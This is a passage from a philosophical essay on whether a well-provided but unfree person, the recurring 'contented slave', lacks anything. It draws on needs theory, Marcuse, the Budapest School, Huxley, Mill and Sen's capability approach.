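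Soper (1993), reviewing Doyal and Gough's *A Theory of Human Need*, explains that they set a standard for each level of autonomy. People reach the participation optimum when they have the health and autonomy to choose what they will do within their culture. They reach the critical optimum when they can also question their form of life, try to change it through politics, or leave it for another. Doyal and Gough's practical benchmark was the country with the best overall record, which in the late 1980s was Sweden. A healthy and educated slave might match the average Swede on most of the statistics, and could meet the participation optimum if his owner let him choose his work, so only the critical optimum clearly separates the two.

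That standard has more difficulty with Nora. Suppose her husband lets her read whatever she likes, go to political meetings and campaign for new marriage laws, and would let her emigrate if she asked. She seems to have everything critical autonomy requires, but only with his permission. Doyal and Gough's theory deals much better with a government that bans newspapers than with a husband who could ban them but doesn't. It would cover her case if "political freedom" meant that nobody has unchecked power over her, but their argument about what people must have to act doesn't lead to that meaning.

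It may be easier to argue from freedom to needs than from needs to freedom. *Republican Liberty and Needs* discusses an argument that starts from non-domination and concludes that a state should meet basic needs equally. The argument is plausible because hungry people are easy to control. But it shows only that people who value freedom should care about food. Someone could accept that and still deny that a well-fed slave needs anything more.

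Des Gasper, who writes on development ethics, accused Doyal and Gough of "over-reach". He argued that they derived basic needs from the avoidance of serious harm and then used the result to support much more ambitious claims. He thought critical autonomy deserved a different and stronger defence. Gough concedes that this criticism is "well taken", but thinks that distinguishing the two levels of autonomy gives the theory a firmer basis than Gasper allowed. Gough also borrows Amartya Sen's argument that people need open discussion to work out what their economic needs are.

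Sen's argument is a good reason to want political freedom in a country where officials would otherwise have to guess what people need. It doesn't show that the slave lacks anything, because his owner has already worked out what he needs and provided it.

Gasper also recommended using a narrow idea of need to set minimum standards and a broader one to describe a flourishing life. This suggests a different answer to the puzzle. Needs have thresholds, and Gough says that the goal of bringing everyone up to the threshold implies nothing about inequalities above it. So a needs theorist could agree that the slave has everything he needs but deny that he flourishes, because flourishing takes more than that. One could then treat freedom as what *Distinguishing basic needs and fundamental interests* (2013) calls a fundamental interest. This may well be the most sensible position, but a theorist who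 takes it no longer uses needs to explain what the slave lacks.

Pinzani (2026), in *Needs, Persons, Autonomy*, divides autonomy more finely. At the most basic level, a person can choose between courses of action, as some animals can. An agent can also give reasons for what they do, and other people treat them as responsible for it. Epistemic autonomy also requires that others take the person seriously as someone who knows things. A slave whose word no court would accept lacks some of this, even if his owner listens to him with interest. Most accounts of need would miss this loss. It isn't the same as being under the owner's power, though, since a free man with a strong foreign accent might suffer it too.

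Pinzani puts personal autonomy above these levels. It increases as people define their plans more independently of the models around them. A woman from a patriarchal family gains some autonomy by choosing to live on her own, even if she has to move far away. Hill's Deferential Wife has very little. But Pinzani explains needs partly by the functions a society expects people to perform, and the Deferential Wife performs hers well. He also counts as a need anything without which a person's development would be disturbed. This criterion might apply to her if someone could say how she would have developed undisturbed without assuming that she would have become independent.

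### The same reason as food

A sceptic may feel that this effort is beside the point. Any list that includes autonomy will distinguish the slave from the free gardener, but only because someone chose to include it. If someone else left it off, the two men would count as equal again.

Doyal and Gough reply that autonomy is on the list for the same reason as food, since people need both to pursue their goals. In *Thinking about Human Need*, Doyal also turns the charge of circularity against his critics. People who reject universal needs often say that pluralism is better than dictatorship, presumably because people flourish under it. But he argues that without a theory of need, they can only define flourishing circularly.

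The reply works for the autonomy that the slave already has. He needs to be able to deliberate and choose, just as he needs to eat, and he can do both. The reply also works for one of Doyal and Gough's examples, quoted by Soper. They say that if needs were only preferences, we would find nothing wrong with Huxley's *Brave New World*, where drugs, sex and ignorance produce a contentment "as uniform as it is awful". People whose rulers keep them drugged and ignorant can't make informed choices, so their basic autonomy suffers. The slave is sober and his owner has educated him, so his basic autonomy doesn't suffer in this way.

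The slave lacks freedom from his owner, but he pursues his goals quite successfully without it. The reason for counting food as a need therefore doesn't yet apply to that freedom.

Doyal and Gough define serious harm as disablement in the pursuit of a person's vision of the good, "whatever that vision is". They could try to extend the argument by taking this to cover any vision the person *might* come to have. Berlin made much the same change when he stopped defining freedom by what people actually want. If the slave ever wanted to run a business in the city, his owner could stop him, so on this reading he is disabled now, even though he doesn't want to run one.

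This is probably the best way for a theory of needs to count freedom as a need, but it weakens the comparison with food. People need food for practically every goal they could have, including the ones they already have. The slave needs freedom from his owner for some goals, but not for gardening, seeing his friends or looking after the horses. To show that he needs it anyway, we have to add that being able to change his goals is good for him, even if he never does. Many people would accept this, and since most of us do change our goals, it is a sensible reason for laws that protect everyone's freedom. But it is a claim about the value of freedom, and we can explain why the underfed wife should eat without making a similar claim.

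A needs theorist might instead start from what matters to each person. In the foreword to Reader's *A Philosophy of Need*, Gillian Brock describes Soran Reader's view that people need whatever is central to the being they are, which may include being a parent, a farmer or a householder. This view makes it even harder to show that the slave needs his freedom. He has been a gardener on the estate all his life, and if that is central to who he is, he needs the garden. An owner who freed him and sent him away would be depriving him of something he needs.

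## Critiques of a society that meets every need

Whether or not freedom is a need, a society could try to meet every other need its members have. Marx gave this ideal its best-known wording in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 comments on the draft programme of a German workers' party: "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!"

He arrived at it by criticising equal pay. In the first phase of communism, as he imagined it, each worker would get a certificate for the hours he had worked, less a deduction for common funds, and could exchange it for goods that had taken the same number of hours to make. But strong workers can do more than weak ones, and some workers have more people to support. Suppose two men each hold certificates for 40 hours. One lives alone and can spend all 40 on himself, while the other supports a wife and three children, which leaves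 8 hours' worth of goods for each of the five. Marx thought any equal standard would have this defect, because it measures people in only one respect.

Distribution by need is appealing because it takes account of a worker's wife and children. But the slogan "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" leaves open who decides what people need. In a sense, the contented slave already lives by it, since he works according to his ability and his owner provides for him according to his needs.

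Marx would have rejected the comparison. He expected his principle to apply only once goods were plentiful, people wanted to work for its own sake, and the division of labour no longer enslaved them. He also thought it a mistake to focus mainly on distribution, which he believed followed from who owned the land and the machines. He wrote that a man who owns nothing but his labour power can work, and therefore live, only with the owners' permission. The slave has plenty and loves his work, but he depends on his owner's permission even more than such a man does.

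### Marcuse's false needs

Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher influenced by Marx and Freud, thought that rich industrial societies kept people unfree by satisfying them. *One-Dimensional Man* (Marcuse, 1964) calls the result a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom".

Marcuse argued that people whose standard of living keeps rising have little to gain by opposing the system that supplies it, and something to lose, so opposition comes to seem useless, even neurotic. If a worker watches the same television programmes as his boss and visits the same resorts, Marcuse thought this showed only that the worker now shared the needs that kept the existing order in place, not that class had stopped mattering. He was willing to call such a society totalitarian even if it had several parties and many newspapers, because powerful interests controlled people by manipulating their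 needs.

Marcuse therefore distinguished true needs from false ones. False needs are those that particular social interests impose on people to repress them, and that perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". In his view, they include most of the prevailing needs to relax, to have fun, and to consume as advertisements suggest. Only the vital needs for food, clothing and housing, at the level a society can attain, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction. He judged the rest by whether satisfying them served the best development of all individuals, given the available resources.

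Under this definition, the same need can be false in one person and not in another. The slave's owner encouraged him to love the garden, and that love helps keep him on the estate, so Marcuse could call it a false need. The free gardener loves his garden just as much, but nobody gave him this love in order to control him.

Marcuse accepted that satisfying false needs feels good, but he called the result "euphoria in unhappiness". He held that a need remains false however completely a person identifies with it, and he therefore rejected the claim that well-being is satisfaction. But if satisfied people can't tell which of their needs are false, his view seems to require someone else to judge for them.

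Marcuse asked what tribunal could have the authority to decide, and answered that none could. Individuals must answer for themselves, he wrote, "but only in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. While other people indoctrinate and manipulate them, what they say doesn't count as their own. This leads to a circle:

1. Only free people can say which of their needs are false.
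2. People can't become free until they realise that they are unfree, and their false needs keep them from realising it.
3. To get rid of those needs, someone would have to know which ones they are.
4. Unfree people can't say, and nobody may decide for them.
5. So nobody is in a position to begin.

Marcuse saw the problem, and in the same passage he asks how people who have been so effectively dominated could create the conditions of freedom by themselves. According to Kettler's *Herbert Marcuse* (1976), Marcuse looked for a way out in forces that the system had cast aside but not destroyed. At various times he put his hopes in the working class, social outsiders, repressed erotic instincts, intellectuals and high culture, "never to his own satisfaction".

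Marcuse also considered an educational dictatorship, in which people who know better free the rest. Fitzgerald (1985), in *Human Needs and Politics*, takes this to be his real answer. But Marcuse is more hesitant in the passage Fitzgerald quotes. He admits that the argument for such a dictatorship gives no answer to who would educate the educators. Its only possible excuse, which he calls weak, is that its risks may be no more terrible than those existing societies already run.

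### Who may call a need false

Fitzgerald quotes one of Marcuse's critics, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who asked how Marcuse had acquired the right to tell others what they truly needed and how he had escaped the indoctrination that affected everyone else.

In *On Marcuse*, a review for The New York Review of Books, MacIntyre (1969) accused Marcuse of a "false contempt for the majority". Marcuse had come to argue that an enlightened minority was entitled to suppress harmful opinions. MacIntyre replied that people must expose their beliefs to criticism to be rational, so a minority that silenced its critics would endanger its own rationality, as he thought had happened to Soviet Marxism. He also held that nobody can liberate people from above, because treating them as material to be moulded produces the passivity that Marcuse had originally complained about.

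A critic in Partisan Review (1976) accused Marcuse of contempt for "the expressed needs and wishes of most individuals", and suspected that he would count people as free only once they agreed with him. A man might have plenty of leisure, see no advertisements, have read Marcuse, and still want a hi-fi and a split-level house. Marcuse could accept that these are true needs, or he could say that the man isn't free yet. If he always says the man isn't free yet, then individuals don't, after all, decide which of their needs are true.

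Solinas (2014), in *Sui paradossi della critica esterna*, traces the paternalism to disappointment that workers had not grown poorer and revolted, as Marx had expected. They grew richer instead, and Marcuse treated their prosperity almost as a curse, though it was plainly a gain for families who had been poor. Solinas also argues that Marcuse greatly overestimated the power of ideology. Within a few years of *One-Dimensional Man* there were mass protests in many countries, and by 1972 Marcuse himself had noticed wildcat strikes and discontent among young workers.

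Solinas recommends immanent critique, which starts from the suffering people report. Capitalism, he says, keeps creating desires and then postponing their satisfaction, so critics can hold it to its own promises. This avoids telling contented people that they are wrong about their lives. It also describes most real societies much better, since few people have everything they want. But it depends on frustration, so an immanent critic would have no complaints to work from if a society really satisfied the desires it created. The same is true in the case of the slave, whose owner has kept all his promises.

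In *Marcuse and the Problem of Happiness*, Rachlis (1978) defends Marcuse against the charge of elitism. On this reading, true needs are those that help people develop as freely as their society's resources allow, and false needs are those that blindly reproduce unnecessary domination. Marcuse called such domination "surplus repression", meaning repression beyond what a civilisation requires at its stage of development. Suppose a society could meet everyone's vital needs with 20 hours of work a week, but people work 40 to buy things that advertisers have taught them to want. The extra 20 hours would be a sign of surplus repression, and one could calculate them without knowing what anyone thinks or feels.

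But the calculation can't show that the extra things aren't worth 20 hours, because someone may have thought about it and prefer the house to the leisure. Rachlis's examples of true needs include an end to private property, which suggests how easily a political programme can get into the list. The political theorist William Leiss, whose criticisms Rachlis was answering, had suspected that Marcuse and others were simply prudish about consumption.

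Rachlis gives a better example, the women's movement. Many women came to see their lives differently, although the change was difficult and risky and they could always have settled for a comfortable, false happiness. They did this by talking to one another while still living under the conditions they were criticising, and they needed no tribunal to tell them which of their needs were false.

The example suggests that people can escape Marcuse's circle. They can be free enough to notice one thing wrong with their situation, change it, and then be better placed to notice the next. The circle looks closed because Marcuse writes as though people were either free to answer or not. MacIntyre's defence of open argument supports the gradual process, and Marcuse's readiness to suppress harmful opinions would obstruct it. Still, the process depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. If a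 woman goes to the meetings, listens carefully and decides that she likes her life, Marcuse has no good way to tell whether she is free and disagrees with him or is not yet free.

### The scholars and their library

Liberal critics worry more about the effects of relying on someone else to meet one's true needs than about false needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Adam Smith, who held in the 1760s that "nothing tends so much to corrupt and enervate and debase the mind as dependency". He saw commerce as the remedy because people who buy and sell in a free market deal with each other as equals, so nobody has to be servile to get what he needs.

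Smith and Marx both objected to people's dependence on another person, but they blamed opposite causes. Each was right about some markets. A carpenter with fifty customers can offend one of them and still make a living, but a miner in a town with a single mine lives much as Marx described, only with the mine owner's permission.

Kenneth Minogue, a political theorist who published *The Liberal Mind* in 1963, thought appeals to need were dangerous because they could justify expanding government indefinitely. Saying that someone has a need seems to oblige others to meet it, and since there is always another need, officials always have a reason for more power. Econlib explains that Minogue regarded individual moral responsibility as the source of freedom, so he thought people lost freedom when governments took over that responsibility. The Claremont Review of Books points out that the kind of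 government he attacked relies on people's wisdom when they vote for it but then treats them as too foolish to run their own lives.

A needs theorist can reply that the list of needs is short and that needs have to be met only up to a threshold. But someone has to set that threshold, and most governments would have to do a lot to reach Doyal and Gough's benchmark, Sweden.

The philosopher James Griffin gave the example of scholars who can have either an extension to their library or exercise equipment to improve their health. The equipment meets a need, whereas the extension only satisfies a desire, though an informed one. If needs always create the stronger obligation, whoever is paying should buy the equipment, even though the scholars would rather have the extension. It seems odd to insist on giving them what they value less. Griffin concluded that the scholars themselves should weigh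 their needs against the rest of their well-being.

This seems right about the scholars, but the underfed wife also ranks something above her health. If they may trade fitness for books, why may she not trade food for devotion to her family? One difference is that she is malnourished, while the scholars are only out of shape. Another is that her society would punish her for choosing differently, whereas nobody will punish a scholar who votes for the treadmill. A liberal who relies on the punishment is saying that her choice counts only if she is free to make another, much as Marcuse said about everyone.

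Provision also does not always make people dependent in the way Smith feared. A retired teacher and the slave both rely on others for what they need, but the law fixes the teacher's pension. She gets her money whether or not the official who pays it likes her, and she can go to court if it fails to arrive. The slave gets his dinner because his owner chooses to feed him, so he has to worry about staying in favour.

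### Dictatorship over needs

In Soviet-type societies, according to Ferenc Fehér, Ágnes Heller and György Márkus, people had to worry about it too. The three belonged to the Budapest School, a group of critics whose work Krizan and Kiesche (1985), in *Dictadura sobre las Necesidades*, discuss. They had come out of Marxism, and Heller had written about Marx's own theory of needs. Beilharz (2015), in *Agnes Heller*, connects that early work with the book the three published in 1983, *Dictatorship over Needs*. (Her theory still has admirers. Jacobin's *Ágnes Heller's Theory of Need Is a Vital Political Tool* (2024) recommends it for telling essential needs from artificial ones when raw materials are scarce.)

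The book's title refers to rule by the people who decide what everyone else needs. A ruling group that chose its own members controlled what factories made and who received it, though in theory the party acted for the workers. Walford's review of the book, *Needs Under Dictatorship*, quotes its definition of Soviet planning as "an integrated system of binding orders". Planners gave orders to everyone below them rather than forecasting what people would want and preparing for it, and without a market they got little information about what people lacked.

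For example, suppose a couple with a baby need a bigger flat. The planners have set a standard amount of space per person, and the couple's flat meets it. They can't rent elsewhere, because the state owns all the flats, and they can't vote for different planners. They can only try to please someone at the housing office, and if they get a bigger flat, it is a favour. Fehér, Heller and Márkus observed that the state presented everything people got from it, down to heating and theatre tickets, as the gift of a stern but kindly father. People had no right to these things and had not received them in exchange for anything.

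These societies did not meet every need. According to a passage quoted in Partisan Review (1985), the bureaucracy had to be inefficient because its real purpose was to "defer the satisfaction of the population's needs". People who are always waiting for a flat have a reason to behave. One might therefore think that shortage was the problem, and that richer or more competent planners would have deserved no criticism.

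To test this, suppose the planners know exactly what everyone needs and have enough of it. The couple get their flat the week the baby is born. Much of what was wrong is gone, including the waiting and the flattery. But the planners still decide what counts as enough, and the couple can't challenge or replace them, so the planners are in the same position as the slave's owner. If the couple came to want something outside the plan, such as a newspaper that criticised it, they would find out how little control they had over their own comfort.

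Marcuse was less worried about planners. He thought that if a society directed its industry towards vital needs, central control of production "would not prevent individual autonomy, but render it possible", because people would no longer have to struggle for a living. He may have been right about the struggle, but he assumed the controllers would serve people's needs without using those needs to rule them, and nothing about central control makes that likely. To give people some protection, his proposal would at least have to let them dismiss the planners and take them to court.

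### The Savage and the Controller

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes planners who have solved the problem of shortage by shaping wants as well as goods. The state grows people in bottles, fits each caste for its work, and supplies everyone with sex, entertainment and soma, a drug with no hangover. John, whom the others call the Savage, grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with a volume of Shakespeare. Near the end he argues with Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers. Mond's argument goes roughly like this:

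1. A society should make its people happy and stay stable.
2. People are happy when "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".
3. Great art, unrestricted science, religion and passionate attachments give people wants that nobody can reliably satisfy.
4. Conditioning can prevent these wants from forming.
5. So a society should prevent them, and satisfy the wants that remain.

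The Savage replies with a different one:

1. Nobility, heroism and real poetry are possible only where people can suffer and fail.
2. A society that removes all suffering and failure therefore removes them too.
3. He wants them more than he wants comfort.
4. So this society is a bad one for him, however well it provides.

In *Brave New World*, Mond says the Savage is claiming "the right to be unhappy" and lists what comes with it, including old age, disease, hunger and constant fear about tomorrow. After a long silence, the Savage claims them all.

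Readers tend to side with the Savage, but his third premise is about what *he* wants. A preference theorist can agree that he is badly off, since he isn't getting it, but he has shown nothing about the people around him. When he says that he likes the inconveniences, Mond answers that "we" don't, and this is true of most citizens. To criticise their lives, the Savage would have to claim that poetry and danger are good even for people conditioned never to want them. He acts on a belief like this earlier in the novel, when he tells a crowd of hospital workers that he will make them free whether they want it or not, and starts a riot by throwing their soma out of a window.

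Mond has a better case than readers usually allow. He has read Shakespeare and the Bible, so he knows what he is withholding. As a young physicist he had to choose between exile, where he could have continued doing real science, and training to become a Controller. He also has evidence. When the Controllers settled Cyprus with only members of the highest caste, civil war broke out within six years and most of them died. When they cut the working day in Ireland to four hours, people became restless and took more soma. Citizens who don't fit in go to live on islands among others like them. And the Savage got his tastes from his upbringing, as everyone else did.

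The Cyprus and Ireland experiments prove less than Mond thinks. Their subjects had all been through the state's conditioning, so the results show how people trained for one way of life react when they suddenly have to live another. They might have learned to live that way in time. Mond's point about the Savage's upbringing is harder to answer, but it applies equally to Mond's own preference for stability.

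The islands are Mond's best reply to anyone who calls the citizens prisoners, but they are also the weakest part of his case, because he decides who goes. He remarks that since he makes the laws, he can also break them. He tells the Savage that he is welcome to his unhappiness, but Mond still decides where the Savage may have it. When the Savage then asks to join his friends on an island, Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment.

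Mond also bans a scientific paper that he admires, because it might lead the cleverer citizens to doubt that happiness is the highest good. If their contentment showed that they had the best life, he would have less reason to keep these doubts from them. A defender of the ban could reply that the doubts would make people miserable without making them wiser. That may be true, but the ban prevents the citizens from judging it for themselves.

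### Whether to believe people who say they are content

Marcuse, the liberals and the Budapest authors would have agreed that the citizens of Mond's world do not govern themselves. The state provides for them very well but, like a well-kept slave, they have no say over who provides for them or what counts as provision.

Griffin and Marcuse would disagree about how much to trust what people say in a society that meets every need. Suppose such a society holds a referendum on whether to keep its planners, and 95 percent vote yes. Griffin's argument about the scholars suggests taking the voters at their word, since they are judging their own well-being. Marcuse, who wrote that "Free election of masters does not abolish the masters or the slaves," would not do so if the planners had shaped what the voters want.

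If Smith is right that depending on other people's provision debases the mind, the voters may be the people whose judgement a liberal should trust least. But a liberal who discounts their votes for this reason treats them much as Marcuse would, and must explain in turn how he escaped being debased himself.

One can avoid some of this difficulty by asking what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way. If the planners would have left office, and must face another vote in a few years, the voters have some control over them, whatever anyone thinks of the voters' tastes. If the planners would have stayed, the 95 percent were only expressing approval. This question fits the Budapest critics' complaint about power, and it can be answered without knowing what the voters were thinking. But the answer doesn't show that voters who would vote yes every time are better off for having that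 control.

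## Freedom as part of well-being, and as a value apart from it

If control over the planners makes contented voters better off, then freedom must be good for people even when they would be just as satisfied without it. Many philosophers accept this and count freedom as part of well-being, so on their view the contented slave's life is going less well than he believes. Others think freedom is something people owe one another. On that view, the owner may be wronging the slave even if the slave is faring well.

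### Mill on choosing for oneself

Mill, in *On Liberty*, called individuality "one of the leading essentials of well-being". By individuality he meant, roughly, living by one's own judgement and character instead of by custom. His main argument is that people learn to perceive, judge and prefer well only by practice, as muscles strengthen only with use, and that they get this practice only by making choices. Someone who does a thing because everyone does it makes no choice, so he gets no practice. Planning his own life would require him to observe, predict, decide and then stick to his decision.

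Mill accepted that other people might guide a man along a good path he had not chosen for himself, but asked what such a man would be worth as a human being. Even if machines in human form could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, Mill thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them.

Mill applied the argument to desires as well. He complained that it never occurred to most people to want anything unusual, so they didn't have to give up what they wanted in order to fit in. Hill's Deferential Wife sounds like one of these people, and her contentment would not have reassured Mill.

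Mill's comparison of choosing to exercising a muscle is persuasive for people who hardly ever decide anything. But this slave decides what to plant and when, and he gets more practice at choosing than a free gardener who copies his father's garden every year. Mill also wrote that even despotism does not have its worst effects while individuality survives under it. Most slave owners want obedience, which leaves their slaves little to decide, so Mill's argument is a good reason to oppose slavery in general, but it doesn't show what this slave lacks.

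Mill also doubted that the argument would convince people who had no desire for liberty, so he told them what they could gain from other people's freedom, such as discoveries and better ways of living that they could copy. The slave could accept this and be glad that free people exist without wanting to be free.

### Autonomy on the list

An objective-list theorist can put autonomy on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version on which living one's own life in an informed and reflective way is itself a good. Perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka say that something is a good of this kind because it perfects human nature. Other theorists think that the goods on the list need not have anything in common except that each makes a life better. If asked how they know what belongs there, they can say that they rely on reflective judgement, as hedonists and desire theorists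 must in the end.

It matters which kind of autonomy these theorists choose. Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, defines well-being as happiness in a worthwhile life. Such a life requires autonomy, which Badhwar takes to be the disposition to think for oneself about important matters. It also requires a disposition to seek the truth about those matters and live accordingly. The contented slave could have both dispositions, as Epictetus may have. To explain what the slave lacks, the theorist has to look at his situation as well as his character.

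### Fasting and starving

Amartya Sen's capability approach considers what people could do as well as what they actually do. He explained it in the 1980s in lectures on the standard of living, which are now online from the Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). A functioning is something a person does or is, such as entertaining friends or being well nourished. A capability is the ability to achieve a functioning. A way of living can be described as a bundle of functionings, and a person's capability set contains every bundle they could have.

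Suppose two women each live on 900 kilocalories a day and have lost the same amount of weight. One has no other food, while the other has plenty but is fasting for religious reasons. The first woman's only option is to be underfed, whereas the second also has the option of being well fed.

Asking the women how they feel might not reveal the difference, since the poor woman may have resigned herself to hunger and be as calm as the other. Sen suggests describing more fully what they are doing. The second woman is choosing not to eat when she could, which is impossible for someone without food. He calls this a "refined" functioning because the description includes the alternatives.

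Sen also imagines that he can choose among four styles of life, A, B, C and D, and chooses A. Then B, C and D become unavailable. In standard consumer theory, a set of options is worth as much as the best option in it:

V({A, B, C, D}) = v(A) = V({A})

On that theory he has lost nothing. Sen replies cautiously that it is "not absurd" to think the person's standard of living has fallen, but adds that it is largely right to judge living standards by what people actually achieve. So if A is life on the estate, the slave may be only slightly worse off than a free man who would also choose A. Most people who object to the slave's life think he is missing more than that.

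The underfed wife's case shows why comparing bundles matters. Like the woman who is fasting, she has food in the house, but she can only be underfed and respected or well fed and despised, whereas her husband can be well fed and respected. Sen follows Adam Smith in treating the ability to appear in public without shame as part of a person's living conditions, so her community has removed a valuable bundle from her set. Even once she has enough to eat, she can't stop deferring without losing her neighbours' respect, whether or not she minds.

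The approach also treats Ruth and Clara alike, since each of them can use only the library, whatever she used to want.

### Comparing people's options

To assess people's lives in this way, we have to decide which functionings and capabilities are valuable and then find out who has them. If one person does at least as well as another in every respect and better in at least one, we don't need to weigh these against each other. The free gardener matches the slave in every other way but can also leave, so he is better off if being able to leave has any value.

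Weights matter when each person is ahead in some respect, though rough weights are often enough. Compare the slave with a free labourer who goes hungry in bad winters. Suppose that, out of 10, the slave scores 9 for nourishment and 2 for his choice of work and home, while the labourer scores 6 and 8. If nourishment has weight *w* and choice has weight 1 − *w*, their totals are:

- Slave: 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w*
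- Labourer: 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 2*w*

The slave counts as better off only if *w* is more than two-thirds. People who agree that *w* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 can therefore agree that the labourer is better off, even if they disagree about its exact value. People who agree only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.8 can't rank the two men, and Sen sees nothing embarrassing in admitting this.

In the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Sen compares China and India, using figures from the early 1980s. Life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and China's literacy rate was about twice India's. But China had suffered a major famine in 1959–61, and its citizens had less access to news. Sen also looked for discrimination against women in India by comparing death rates, illness and undernourishment, which didn't require asking the women whether they were satisfied.

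However, most of these figures record what happened to people, not what they could have done, which is harder to observe. If the slave never tries to leave, his behaviour doesn't show whether anyone would stop him. An investigator would have to find out what the law allows, what orders the owner has given, and what happened to other slaves who tried.

Counting options isn't enough either, since a rich owner could offer his slave fifty pastimes that a poor free gardener can't afford. Sen agrees that the quality of the options matters as well as the number. If *x* is better than *y*, and *y* is better than *z*, then having *x* and *z* as options is better than having *y* and *z*. A person with one good option can even have more freedom than a person with one bad option, although neither has a choice.

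Somebody then has to judge which options are good. If the slave's own values decide, and he sees no value in life outside the estate, he loses little by being denied that life. His society's accepted standards don't help him if that society approves of slavery. Sen has appealed instead to what people have reason to value, leaving them to work this out by reflection and discussion. *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson, 2016) argues that this procedure can't be neutral, partly because it assumes that deliberation is valuable.

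Martha Nussbaum is more willing to specify the options. Her list of ten central capabilities includes practical reason and control over one's political and material environment, and a slave clearly lacks that control. The list therefore gives a definite verdict, but that verdict depends on her judgement that such control is essential to a dignified human life, and a contented slave might disagree.

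### Options that depend on someone's favour

Nora's case is difficult for the capability approach because, in the simplified version, her husband lets her do almost anything, so her capability set may be as large as a single woman's. Pettit (2001) answers in *Capability and Freedom* that an option someone has only by another person's favour isn't enough for capability.

Pettit's example is an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He provides food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and flights to the best hospitals abroad. People are free to refuse all of it, and he will probably go on being generous. Pettit thinks they are much better off than before but still lack capability, because nothing obliges the ruler to continue. If they can get still more by flattering him and his family, they sacrifice their "very status as persons" to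 get it.

The test cases then look like this:

| | What they do and are | What else they could do | Who can take this away at will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free gardener | Healthy, with friends and work he loves | Change jobs or move away | Nobody |
| Contented slave | The same | Very little, if his owner would fetch him back | His owner |
| Simplified Nora | Comfortable and doing as she pleases | Almost anything | Her husband |
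| Underfed wife, once well fed | Healthy and respected | Stop deferring, but lose that respect | Her community |

None of these entries depends on how content anyone is. Nora differs from a free woman only in the last column, not in the number or quality of her options, so the verdict on her depends on Pettit's addition to Sen's approach. The philosopher G. A. Cohen in effect rejected that addition, since he thought that what matters is what people have access to, however they came to have it. Pettit suspects that Cohen overlooked cases like the generous ruler, but Cohen could instead have considered the case and decided that the subjects were fine as long as the ruler stayed generous.

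Cohen also complained that Sen's approach exaggerated the importance of activity, since people benefit from many things that others do for them. Pettit replies that freedom requires a person's preferences to control what happens, but doesn't always require the person to do the choosing. If doctors follow an unconscious patient's known wishes about treatment, she has some control over it. Similarly, the police can make people freer by preventing muggings.

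This reply also helps with the worry that options can be a burden. A diner who hates menus can ask a friend to order for her and keep the power to overrule him. But some options are a burden even to people who don't use them. Suppose a woman inherits a house she can't legally sell. Her relatives accept this, and they all get along. Then the law changes, and they pester her to sell and take offence when she refuses.

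A capability theorist can describe her loss without denying that she has gained an option. She used to be able to keep both the house and her relatives' good will, and now she can't. Adding an option can thus remove a combination that was available before, so a larger set of options isn't always better. The slave might have the same complaint after his owner frees him, if he liked living on the estate without having to decide each spring whether to stay.

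### When freedom leaves someone cold

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common objection to objective list theories of well-being is that they are elitist, because they count some things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them.

Hybrid theories try to meet this objection by holding that something benefits a person only if it is valuable and the person also enjoys it, wants it or thinks well of it. Badhwar treats friendship, achievement and the appreciation of beauty this way. On this view, someone with bad values lacks well-being even if he approves of them and takes joy in them.

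Suppose friendship, gardening and freedom are all valuable. The slave has and loves the first two, while the free gardener has and loves all three, so the gardener is better off. But if the slave's owner freed him, his freedom would do him no good until he came to care about it. If the gardener never thinks about his freedom, it does him no good either, and the two men are equally well off.

The example of the gardener who values his freedom seems to settle the matter in favour of freedom, but a hybrid theorist still has to explain why freedom differs from other goods, such as opera. If the gardener also loves opera and the slave doesn't care for it, then by the same reasoning the gardener has another good that the slave lacks. Yet few people would call the slave's life seriously defective because it lacks opera.

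Badhwar's theory suggests an explanation, which is that people can choose among many worthwhile pursuits but everyone needs autonomy. A theorist could say that everyone needs freedom from an owner too. The slave would then lack well-being however happy he was, and once freed he would have it only if he also became happy in his new life. This fits what many people would hope for, that he be free and glad of it. However, the theory now requires freedom whether or not he cares about it. His lack of enthusiasm for freedom explains why freeing him might not help at once, but only the separate requirement explains what is wrong with his life now.

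L. W. Sumner, who holds that well-being is authentic happiness, objects to requirements of this kind. A perfectly virtuous or accomplished person can be miserable, so he thinks these standards measure something other than well-being. Badhwar replies that this shows only that virtue and accomplishment are not enough for well-being; they could still be necessary. The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that they are necessary, and the contented slave is the kind of person the two sides disagree about.

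Another option is to require only that people *would* care about a good if they were rational and informed, but this won't help with a slave who knows all about life in the city and still prefers his garden.

### Whether capabilities improve on needs

In the 1970s and early 1980s, people who worked on global poverty mostly used the language of basic needs. Sen's approach then displaced that language, and the United Nations adopted his approach for its Human Development Index. Sen thought the older approach focused on commodities, such as food and housing, when it should have focused on what people could do with them. A man with a parasite and a fast metabolism may buy more food than another man and still be worse nourished, so comparing their commodities would wrongly rank him as better off.

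The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unfair to most needs theorists, whose lists include things like employment and companionship. Doyal and Gough's two basic needs, health and autonomy, aren't commodities. Meeting needs also doesn't have to mean delivering things to passive recipients, since a government can offer people what they need and let them decide whether to take it.

Sen also worried that emphasizing minimum requirements might weaken opposition to inequality above the minimum. The slave is already above the usual minimum, and we can use capabilities to describe what else he could be missing.

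But not all capabilities are important. Being able to buy a fancy sports car is a capability, and hardly anybody has a moral duty to provide it. Capability theorists have therefore had to distinguish basic capabilities from the rest. This gives them much the same task as needs theorists, and their list of basic capabilities may be nearly identical to a list of needs. They still have to argue that being able to leave one's owner is basic, as being able to eat is.

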